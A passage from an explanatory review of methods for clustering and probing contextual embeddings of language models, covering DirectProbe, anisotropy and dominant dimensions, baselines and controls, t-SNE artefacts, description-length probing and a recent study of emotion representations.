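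They applied the method to the embeddings of five models on five tasks, including part of speech and the meaning of prepositions. They found exactly one group per label in 24 of the 25 combinations. Across BERT-base's layers, the smallest distance rose and then fell, roughly in line with the accuracy of the best classifier. Fine-tuning on classifying the relation between two nouns raised the smallest distance in the last layer from 0.42 to 4.73 and the accuracy from 86.9% to 90.0%.

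The distances also indicate which labels a classifier will confuse. For the noun relations, 20 of the 45 pairs of labels fell into the lowest third of the range of distances, and these pairs accounted for 93% of the errors. For syntactic links, pairs in the lowest third accounted for 99.97% of the errors, but this is weaker evidence because they made up 86% of all pairs. Frequency may explain part of the pattern. Adding points to a group can enlarge its hull but never shrink it, so common labels tend to lie closer to others, and they also have more items to misclassify.

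### One group per label can be easy to get

DirectProbe finds one group per label whenever a flat boundary can separate every pair of labels. In a space with many dimensions, this is a weak requirement. If $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions have no special alignment, the share of all two-way labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

$$2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

which is also the chance that $n-1$ coin tosses give at most $d$ heads. For vectors of 768 numbers, every labelling of up to 769 items is separable, and so are half of all labellings of 1,538 items. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, which DirectProbe uses for pairs of words, the limits are 1,537 and 3,074.

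The training sets contain thousands of items, but the algorithm compares only two labels at a time:

| Task | Labels | Training items | BERT-base vector length | Average items in two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 46 | 4,282 | 768 | 186 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 4,282 | 768 | 214 |
| Part of speech | 17 | 16,860 | 768 | 1,984 |
| Noun relation | 10 | 8,000 | 1,536 | 1,600 |
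| Syntactic link | 47 | 42,081 | 1,536 | 1,791 |

If the labels were random and equally common, the algorithm would almost certainly find one group per label on every task except part of speech. Real label frequencies are much less even, and two frequent labels together may exceed the limits, so the published results are not necessarily trivial. Rerunning the algorithm on shuffled labels with the same frequencies would test this, but Zhou and Srikumar report no such control.

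The number of groups can also be too strict a measure, because a few awkward words can block many mergers without making the category much harder to predict. In the one exception among the 25 combinations, RoBERTa-large produced 1,487 groups for 17 parts of speech, even though a linear classifier fitted all but about five of the training words (99.97%). On new words, the best classifier for RoBERTa-large reached 94.3%, compared with 89.5% for BERT-large, which had exactly 17 groups.

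New items provide a better test because random labels would fail it. Zhou and Srikumar assigned each test item to the nearest group and counted how often the labels agreed. With BERT-base, they agreed 93.6% of the time for part of speech, close to the best trained classifier's 94.1%, and 80.3% of the time for noun relations, compared with 86.4%. But using labelled examples to assign new items is itself a form of supervised classification, even if Zhou and Srikumar call it a by-product.

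### From no labels to full supervision

The designs differ in how much they take from the labels and in whether they reshape the vectors:

| Design | What the labels supply | What remains open | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, k chosen from the vectors | Nothing | Number and content of the groups | Original |
| K-means, k set to the number of categories | One number | Content of the groups | Original |
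| SyntDEC | The number of categories and help with settings | Content of the groups | Learned |
| Latent subclass learning | A yes-or-no answer per item and help with settings | Division of the "yes" items | Learned |
| DirectProbe | The fine label of every training item | Groups per label and the distances between them | Original |
| Supervised probe | The fine label of every training item | How well the labels can be predicted | Learned boundaries |

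Latent subclass learning is closer to clustering in how it uses labels, but it can select and combine features more freely, much as a probe can. A match between its subclasses and the fine labels is informative because the method could have divided the entities differently.

DirectProbe, by contrast, leaves the vectors unchanged but uses every fine label to build the groups. The groups' purity is therefore always 1, and their agreement with the labels is not evidence that the embeddings encode the categories. The method's results describe decodability geometrically, in terms of how easily the categories can be separated. Two labels can have separate convex hulls even when k-means would split each label's vectors between clusters.

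## Baselines and controls: what else can produce clusters

Clustering depends on the distances between vectors, which can reflect any difference between them, including a word's position in the text or a single number in the vector that is far larger than the rest. A match between clusters and labels is therefore evidence of an encoded category only if simpler factors such as these would not produce the same match.

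### The narrow cone and its largest dimensions

Contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine similarity of random pairs of words as a baseline. If that average is 0.99, occurrences of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are further apart than random words, although without the baseline 0.95 would seem to show that context hardly affects a word's embedding.

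Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so one can compute how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe, the average similarity was only 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension contributed much more than a tenth of it. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 contributed about 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the largest such dimension has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

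A large mean alone does little harm, because it adds a similar amount to every pair. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and computed how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining dimensions could explain:

| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
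| BERT, layer 12 | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |
| word2vec | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 99% | 95% |

In the upper layers of BERT and XLNet, one dimension largely determines which tokens count as similar. The results were much the same for Euclidean distance, which k-means uses. At layer 0, removing one dimension made almost no difference in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. Since the distortion mainly affects contextual embeddings, comparing raw distances can make static embeddings look better than they should.

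Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Clusters can therefore reflect a difference that has little effect on the model's predictions.

These dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's absolute position, so clusters could separate early tokens from late ones. Word frequency may also affect the clusters. Marques and colleagues use cosine distance because a vector's length reflects frequency and position as well as meaning, but they don't measure how this affects clusters. A simple check is to divide the words into frequency bands and compute the AMI between the bands and the clusters. If the categories also differ in frequency, a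 high AMI means that frequency could explain part of the match between the clusters and the labels.

### Centring, scaling and compression

Centring subtracts the mean vector from every vector, which leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so k-means returns the same clusters given the same initialization. Cosine similarity can change, however. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but if they are the whole sample, centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. K-means therefore need not be affected when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, pointing in similar directions, though it will be affected by a few dimensions with very high variance.

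Standardisation also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. In the earlier example of "bank", with ±10 for text type and ±1 for meaning, standardisation makes both coordinates ±1, so grouping by text type and grouping by meaning fit the data equally well. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and that the upper layers no longer seemed worse than the lower ones.

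The effect of standardisation varies with the text. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), the rank correlation between cosine similarities before and after standardisation was 0.96 for Llama 2 on natural English sentences but only 0.65 on neutral ones. For the other contextual models, it was at least 0.86 on every set of sentences.

Standardisation can also hide real clusters. Suppose that two equally large groups lie 10 apart in the first of 100 dimensions, and that every dimension has a variance of 1 within each group. The mean squared distance between points is 200 within a group and 300 between groups. The separation raises the first dimension's total variance to 26, so standardisation shrinks only that dimension. Afterwards the mean squared distances are about 198 and 202, so the between-group figure is only 2% larger than the within-group figure, down from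 50%. A linear probe could still separate the groups as well as before, because it can give the first dimension a larger weight.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites evidence that spreading vectors evenly in all directions need not improve clustering, and summarises *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) as arguing that evenly spread vectors and well-separated groups are competing goals. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that vectors that are strongly anisotropic (unevenly spread) overall become much more even after clustering them and centring each cluster. Some of the anisotropy may therefore come from the groups a researcher is looking for.

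PCA can remove noise, as it seems to have done for GPT-2 in the domain study, but it will also keep a dominant dimension that is unrelated to the category. Reducing the unscaled "bank" vectors to a single component, for example, would lose the word's meaning and keep only text type. Researchers should choose these preprocessing steps before they see the labels, or report both raw and standardised results.

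### Five baselines

Each of the following baselines removes part of what could produce a match. The real embeddings have to score clearly higher.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | The number of clusters | Agreement from dividing the items at random |
| Shuffled labels | The actual clusters and the category sizes | Agreement by chance, given those sizes |
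| Word counts | Which words each text contains | Shared vocabulary as the whole explanation |
| Static embeddings | The words and their usual associations | Word identity and context-free meaning as the whole explanation |
| Untrained model | The architecture, the word pieces and their positions | Structure that arises without training |

Comparison with random clusters is the weakest test and is mainly useful for catching calculation errors, such as the impossible chance purities in the domain study. An ordinary shuffle of the labels treats all items as independent, but sentences from the same document share an author and a subject, so the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents. Marques and colleagues reduce the dependence between items by taking only the first occurrence of a word in each article, though they acknowledge that their toolkit has no shuffled baseline.

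To build a word-count baseline, the researcher represents each text by how often it contains each word and clusters these vectors in the same way as the contextual embeddings. When the items are single words, the researcher can count letter sequences instead. Static embeddings are a stricter baseline because they also place related words near each other.

A static baseline should score about 0 in studies of one word form, but it can score higher if a study combines different forms of a verb. According to *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, contextual embeddings of verbs separate by tense, and different senses in the same tense tend to be closer together than the same sense in different tenses.

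An untrained model has the same layers as the trained model but random weights. It still gives every word its own vector, so the occurrences of "the" may well form a cluster even after attention mixes in the neighbouring words. Such clusters alone would produce some agreement with part-of-speech tags. Comparing the trained model with this baseline shows what learning added, but not which learned property the clusters reflect.

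None of the five baselines can rule out a learned property that merely correlates with the category, as format can with topic.

### A disputed static baseline

Shani and colleagues show how much a result can depend on one baseline. Their 1,049 items come from three psychology studies, published in 1973, 1975 and 1978, in which people rated how well items such as "robin" fit categories such as "bird". They count 34 categories in the pooled data. They took static embeddings from each model's input layer and contextual embeddings from sentences of the form "This is a [item]." They then averaged the vectors of each item's word pieces and ran k-means.

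Shani and colleagues report that all of the more than 40 models agreed with the human categories better than chance. The mean AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings, compared with 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. They also report that word2vec and GloVe rivalled the best layers of modern models.

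On these figures, most of the agreement is present before the model uses any context. The sentence is the same for every item, so the surrounding words don't explain the remaining 0.10. The higher layers must be adding learned information about the item itself or combining its word pieces into a better vector.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used the same items and the same sentence but found a much lower static baseline:

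| | Shani and colleagues | Bolik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 40, mostly decoders | Eight decoders |
| Clustering | K-means | K-medoids with cosine distance |
| Static AMI | About 0.45 on average | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| AMI at the best layer | About 0.55 on average | 0.30 to 0.49 |

Neither the choice of models nor the AMI formula can easily explain the static gap. Decoders also make up most of the models in the first study. Bolik and colleagues normalise by the larger entropy, and the arithmetic mean of the two entropies is at least half of that. Switching to the mean would at most double the score, even with the correction for chance, so their highest static value would be no more than 0.25.

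The clustering algorithm could matter more. K-medoids uses an actual item as the centre of each cluster, while k-means uses an average, in which the peculiarities of individual items partly cancel out. This could give k-means a considerable advantage when the categories differ only slightly, as they may in static embeddings. Neither study ran both algorithms on the same vectors.

A simpler possibility is that the 0.45 figure is wrong. Shani and colleagues also list static AMI scores for each model on each of the three datasets, and none exceeds 0.29, so no average of them could reach 0.45. BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27. Gemma 2 27B scores 0.09 to 0.10, almost the same as the 0.10 that Bolik and colleagues report for Gemma 3 27B. The list omits Word2vec and GloVe, but two models could not raise the mean of more than 40 to 0.45. Bolik and colleagues call their static result consistent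 with the earlier study, which is true of the listed scores but not of the 0.45 figure.

The list also contains errors. Some of its NMI values are negative, which is impossible, and many are lower than the corresponding AMI, although AMI's correction for chance should lower the score. Swapping the two columns would not fix this, because both contain negative numbers. The evidence still favours an AMI near 0.1 for decoders' static embeddings, since an independent study found this with another algorithm. No independent study has checked the strong result for word2vec and GloVe, so it needs replication.

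If the lower baseline is right, the gain from static embeddings to the best layer is 0.2 to 0.4 instead of 0.1, and most of the agreement arises inside the network. Word pieces could partly explain the low static scores, because Llama's tokeniser splits an item into 2.2 pieces on average, and the average of two fragments may carry little information about the whole word. But Gemma uses only 1.65 pieces per item, the same as BERT, and its static scores are still low. Rerunning both algorithms on single-piece items would help to settle the question.

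The study also comes close to including an untrained baseline. In OLMo-7B, a decoder whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training, AMI was near 0 after 1,000 training steps and about 0.45 after 100,000. This is good evidence that the architecture and the word pieces alone don't produce these categories, although the 1,000-step checkpoint had already been trained on about 4 billion tokens.

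### Clusters that exist only in the plot

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how well separated the original groups are. T-SNE first turns the distances $d_{ij}$ from each point $i$ into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours count. The method then arranges points in the plane so that they give similar probabilities. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities and the possible plots stay the same.

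Suppose all squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 4 between them. The silhouette is 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,004 and lowers the silhouette to about 0.0015, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same picture, with two clear clusters. The addition is equivalent to giving each point its own extra dimension, in which only that point differs from the rest. Contextual embeddings may contain something similar, because each sentence adds details that no other sentence shares.

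Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor dataset for a real dataset of 2,638 cells from gene research. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's, even though its groups were much less separated. The distances had the same order in both datasets, so a t-SNE plot can indicate which points are nearest to each other even when there is no real gap between the groups.

A high ARI from k-means also doesn't prove that there are gaps between the groups. For a fixed number of clusters, adding the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of points raises the sum of squares of every possible grouping equally, so the best grouping does not change. The algorithm will find that grouping less reliably, however, because each point pulls its own cluster's centre towards itself. The silhouette of the full vectors can show whether there are gaps.

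Plots can also hide clusters or change for trivial reasons. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data stopped a plot from showing two clear clusters. In another, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all equally far apart, and got very different plots by changing the distances by 1% or less.

The proof covers only t-SNE. UMAP involves randomness, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example where one run placed points from one class in the middle of another, while a second run with the same settings did not. To compare two layers in a plot, Marques and colleagues fit one PCA to both layers together. With a separate PCA for each layer, points could appear to move just because the axes changed.

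### Stable scores and stable clusters

Shani and colleagues repeated k-means with different random starts and found almost no change in AMI. Their scores are therefore stable, but the clusters may still differ between runs. Suppose that law, medicine and religion form three equally distant groups of ten sentences, and a researcher asks for two clusters. K-means has to merge two of the groups, and the random start determines which two. Every such solution has an ARI of 0.55 with the labels, but two different solutions have an ARI of 0.07 with each other.

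The remedy is to compute the ARI between runs as well as between each run and the labels. The same comparison works between different algorithms and between random subsets of the data, using only the items that both subsets share. If k-means, Ward's method and a Gaussian mixture produce similar clusters, the result is unlikely to depend on the cluster shape that one algorithm tends to produce. If their clusters differ, the vectors may still group by category, but in long or unequal groups that k-means divides badly.

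Stability alone doesn't prove that clusters are real, because k-means with two clusters will split a long uniform cloud near the middle every time. A useful baseline is artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance matrix as the embeddings. These data have the same narrow cone and much the same dominant dimensions, but no separate groups. If the embeddings have no higher silhouette score than the artificial data, and their clusters are no more stable, there is little evidence of separate groups.

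### Choosing the layer by its score

Shani and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its AMI with the human categories. Static embeddings have only one layer, so comparing them with the 0.55 figure puts them at a disadvantage.

How much this inflates the score depends on the noise. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would be about 0.04 too high on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effect is probably smaller. It could explain part of a gain of 0.10, but little of a gain of 0.3. Shani and colleagues also used AMI to compare eight sentence templates and four ways of pooling. They say they chose for consistency rather than for the highest score, which limits the inflation but still uses the labels.

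The best layer for one set of labels can also be a poor choice for another. With BERT-large's static embeddings, the rank correlation between the model's similarities and human ratings of item typicality ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 across the three datasets. At the layer with the highest AMI, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.15. A researcher who reports only that layer would conclude that BERT-large represents categories well but barely represents typicality.

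Researchers who want to report a single best layer can choose it on half of the categories and give its score on the other half. They need to treat shuffled labels the same way as the real ones, searching again for the best layer after each shuffle, because the highest of 32 chance scores will usually be above 0.

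## Clustering and probing the same vectors

Choosing a layer by how well its clusters match the labels adds a little supervision to clustering. Probes get much more supervision, and since 2019 researchers have debated how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the vectors rather than from its training. Their arguments are also relevant to clustering.

### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word form a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same every time the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the first contextual layer of ELMo, the small neural network mentioned earlier had a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags, at 97.2%, but reached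 only 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26 points.

Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. On ELMo's second contextual layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and helps the probe there.

The control task must give each word the same random tag every time it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences better than chance, so even a probe that memorises words would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, leaves out this detail and describes the control as random labels for inputs. It also takes high selectivity to mean that the vectors genuinely encode the property, but a selective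 probe can still rely on something that correlates with the property.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, questioning whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The vectors also contribute, because they identify the word. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would therefore be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

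A good control preserves any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control preserves this shortcut by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

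A clustering algorithm never receives the tags, so it cannot memorise random ones, but a cluster that contains only "the" is pure whatever tag "the" has. To measure this effect, researchers can assign one random tag to each word form and compare the same clusters' scores on the random and real tags. Shuffling tags across tokens would miss the effect, because different occurrences of "the" would get different tags. With one cluster per word form, purity in the Penn Treebank would be 93.69% on the real tags and 100% on the random ones, so selectivity would be negative.

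### The cost of describing the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace probe accuracy with description length, which also reflects the effort needed to achieve that accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

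In one version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to encode the next block more briefly. They retrain after each block. With $C$ categories, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 C-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels gives to the next block. A probe that needs few examples produces a short code. Voita and Titov also tested a version that counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, with similar results.

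They repeated the comparison of real and random tags on ELMo with a larger probe:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, probably because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to describe. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed between training runs, while their ranking by description length did not.

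Under this way of counting, the receiver already has the vectors and can cluster them without help, so the sender only has to name the clusters and correct the exceptions. Naming 45 clusters with 45 tags takes 45 × log₂ 45, or about 247 bits. Even the 57,600 weights of SyntDEC would add no bits, because the receiver can learn them from the vectors.

However, encoding the exceptions takes many bits. Clusters with a purity of 77.6%, like SyntDEC's, leave at least 0.45 bits of uncertainty per token, since the uncertainty in bits is never less than twice the error rate. Voita and Titov's probe needed only 0.10 bits per token at layer 1, including the bits needed for learning. The two figures come from different language models, but the gap is large. On a corpus of a million words, a good probe gives a shorter description than clusters do. Clusters give a shorter one when there are few labels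 or when the clusters match the labels very closely.

### The information was already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a basic result of information theory, that processing data cannot add information about it. If a model computes the vectors $R$ from a sentence $S$, then for any label $T$

$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S).$$

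If no two sentences produce the same BERT vectors, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. To measure that information, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds linguistic structure, and no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

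Pimentel and colleagues then estimated how much multilingual BERT adds to static fastText embeddings in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. FastText leaves 0.39 bits of it and BERT leaves 0.23. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five languages, and the difference was less than 9% of the total. In the other six, BERT seemed to contain less information than fastText, which is impossible under their theory. They attribute this to limited training data and conclude that future work should define and measure ease of extraction, which their own estimates already depend on.

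Clusters are computed from the vectors, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the vectors do. An assignment to one of $k$ clusters also carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two clusters. A clustering score is therefore a very poor estimate of how much information the vectors contain.

Clustering can still be useful despite the theorem, because a reversible transformation can move vectors into completely different groups while preserving all their information. The letters of a sentence determine which words are nouns, but representing words by their letters does not put nouns close together. If a model's vectors for nouns are close together, the model has added that arrangement, and clustering can detect it. However, the result depends on distances, which a researcher can change without changing the information.

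### A constructed case

An artificial example shows how much the results of clustering and probing can differ. Suppose each vector is $(3s, c)$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, where $s$ and $c$ are independent and each is +1 or −1 equally often. The category of interest is $c$, and $s$ is some larger difference, such as the source of the text. The vectors form four tight groups, centered at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

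A linear probe recovers $c$ from the sign of the second coordinate almost without error. K-means with two clusters separates the vectors by $s$, for the same reason as in the earlier "bank" example. As k grows, the clusters match $c$ better:

| k | Purity on $c$ | NMI (arithmetic mean) | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With four clusters, each cloud has its own cluster. The cluster then determines $c$ completely, which gives 1 bit of mutual information. The clusters have an entropy of 2 bits and $c$ has an entropy of 1 bit, so NMI is 2 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67. AMI is the same in a large sample. The score is below 1 only because the clusters also separate $s$.

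The first row assumes that the researcher keeps the run with the lowest sum of squares. If the starting centres are two random vectors, about a quarter of runs start with centres that share $s$ and differ in $c$. K-means then usually divides the vectors by $c$ and moves the centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1). It stops there because each vector is at a squared distance of about 9 from its own centre and 13 from the other. This solution has a much higher sum of squares, but it matches $c$ perfectly. A researcher who keeps the run that best fits the labels would report an ARI of 1 instead of 0.

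Rescaling has an equally large effect. After standardisation, the two divisions fit almost equally well, as with "bank", and the starting points of k-means largely determine which one it finds. Multiplying the original second coordinate by 4 moves the clouds to (±3, ±4), and k-means with two clusters then finds $c$. A linear probe can compensate for rescaling by changing a weight, although the common penalty on large weights favours coordinates with a wide range. Rescaling doesn't change the mutual information. The learned matrices in a transformer's next layer can also stretch or shrink a direction, so distances at one layer don't necessarily reflect how much a difference matters to later layers.

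The noise level affects which k has the best silhouette score. With a standard deviation of 0.1, four clusters score higher than two, at about 0.91 to 0.82. With 0.3, two clusters score higher than four, at about 0.79 to 0.73, but a linear probe still recovers $c$ with 99.96% accuracy, and so would four named clusters. A silhouette score that peaks at k = 2 therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack finer groups.

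Clustering can also succeed where a linear probe fails. Suppose the category depends on whether $s$ and $c$ are equal. Every cloud still belongs to a single category, so four clusters have a purity of 1. But no straight line separates (3, 1) and (−3, −1) from the other two clouds, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four clouds correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

In studies that look for truth in a model's vectors, clusters have sometimes matched the labels closely and sometimes differed widely from them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses pairs of inputs in which the same question has opposite answers, so the main difference between the two vectors should relate to truth. PCA and clustering then identified true answers with high accuracy, which the paper treats as a sign that truth may be a salient feature. The paired design helps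 clustering find truth, though, since in the constructed case, subtracting two vectors with the same $s$ and opposite $c$ would remove $s$ entirely.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) tested the approach on more data. On the DBpedia dataset, k-means, PCA and the 2022 paper's own method all scored around chance, while a linear probe trained with logistic regression solved the task. The authors suggest that the information was linearly encoded but perhaps not salient enough for methods without labels to find. When prompts contained the random words "banana" or "shed", the 2022 method sometimes separated the prompts by those words instead of separating true answers from false ones.

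### Emotions in seven models

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They applied k-means and linear probes to the same vectors from seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The data were 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each with one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). They also merged the labels into seven families and into four classes: positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

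Iyer and colleagues gave each model comments with a prompt that asked which emotion each comment expressed. At every layer, they took the vector at the last position of each input, scaled it to length 1, and clustered the comments by these vectors. With 28 clusters, AMI peaked between 0.171 and 0.213, depending on the model, in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Larger models did not do consistently better.

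They then varied k from 2 to 35 at each model's best layer. The silhouette score was highest at k = 2 in all seven models. For comments labeled positive or negative, the two clusters matched the labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.783 to 0.837, where guessing would give 0.5. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit neatly into this positive-negative division.

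This is good evidence that the difference between positive and negative emotion is large in these vectors, but weaker evidence that the vectors form two separate groups. The silhouette score is undefined for k = 1, so a single elongated cloud might also have scored best at k = 2. The ARI between runs with different starts ranged from 0.685 to 0.992, so in some models the border between the clusters moved considerably.

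The probes recovered much finer distinctions. They learned from 70% of the comments, and their macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels, comes from comments held out for testing. The table gives the lowest and highest value among the seven models. The last column is for answers that the models wrote themselves when given the list of labels:

| Labels | Clusters needed for 95% of peak AMI | Probe, macro F1 | Written answers, macro F1 |
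|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 13 to 17 | 0.360 to 0.404 | 0.055 to 0.289 |
| 7 families | 3 to 6 | 0.514 to 0.556 | 0.113 to 0.366 |
| 4 classes | 2 to 4 | 0.623 to 0.654 | 0.219 to 0.433 |

Clustering errors were more common between related emotions. With 28 clusters, two comments with different emotions from the same family shared a cluster 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for emotions from different families. Fear and nervousness was one of the three most frequently combined pairs in every model. The average vectors of the 28 emotions also spread over the equivalent of 8 to 12 dimensions, more than the one dimension that a scale from negative to positive would need.

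Iyer and colleagues call the pattern "overcompression" relative to the 28 labels. The probes show that much of the finer information is still there, so "the vectors differ most between positive and negative" would be a safer description than a term that suggests information was lost. Not every merger is a failure, since the human annotators of GoEmotions agreed relatively little on nervousness.

The scores depend heavily on the prompt and on the choice of vector. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, AMI on the 28 labels was 0.106 without the question about emotion and 0.171 with it. Also listing the 28 labels in the prompt gave 0.135. Averaging the vectors of the comment's tokens, instead of using the last position, lowered the score from 0.171 to 0.045, and averaging over the whole prompt gave 0.042. The last position is where the model starts to produce its answer, so the clusters may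 partly reflect the answer it is about to give. They show how the model arranges comments when asked about emotion, and it may arrange them differently without that question.

Iyer and colleagues chose this set-up because it matched the labels best on that one model, then used it for all seven. The choice of prompt and position is therefore less of a concern for the other six, but the best layer in each model still depends on the labels.

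Related emotions tended to share clusters across nearby layers, different values of k and different k-means starts. This tendency was much less consistent under agglomerative clustering with cosine distance, where same-family pairs shared clusters more often than other pairs in 35% to 93% of settings, depending on the model. That test also capped each emotion at 100 comments. The full data has 12,823 comments for "neutral" and only 39 for grief, and this imbalance may have partly shaped the original clusters. Without a k-means run on balanced data, the effects of the algorithm, the distance measure and the sample can't be separated.

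### Putting both methods on one scale

AMI and macro F1 are on different scales, so an AMI of 0.2 and a macro F1 of 0.4 do not mean that the probes found twice as much as the clusters. AMI measures shared information, so common labels influence it most, whereas macro F1 gives a rare label such as grief as much weight as a common one such as neutral. A clustering with an AMI of 0.67 can also allow perfect classification, as in the four-cloud example.

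To compare clustering fairly with a probe, a researcher can turn the clusters into a classifier. They run k-means on the training vectors without the labels, give each cluster the most common label among its training items, and give each test vector the label of the nearest centre. They then compute macro F1 and accuracy for these predictions as they would for the probe. They can also treat the probe's predicted labels as clusters and compute their AMI with the true labels. They should use the same scaling for both methods and choose the layer for each on a separate validation set.

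With 28 emotions, a rare label such as grief might not be the most common label in any cluster, which would give it an F1 of 0. Results for several values of k, and for data with equal numbers of each emotion, would show how much of the gap this explains.

The two classifiers would still use very different numbers of labels. To equalize them, one could label only the comment closest to each cluster centre and train the probe on those same 28 comments. Gradually adding labelled comments would show how many the probe needs to outperform the clusters. This resembles the code of Voita and Titov, which also gives a better score to probes that learn from few examples.

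The nearest-average classifier that Coenen and colleagues used for word senses would help explain any remaining gap. It uses all the labels but cannot give some directions more weight than others. In the constructed case it recovers $c$ almost perfectly, because the averages for the two values of $c$ lie near (0, 1) and (0, −1). The distances are therefore good enough to classify with, and k-means with two clusters fails because it lacks the labels needed to compute those averages. If the nearest-average classifier had also failed and only the probe had worked, the problem would lie in the distances. Iyer and colleagues report neither results for this classifier nor scores for named clusters.

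### Why success with few clusters counts for more

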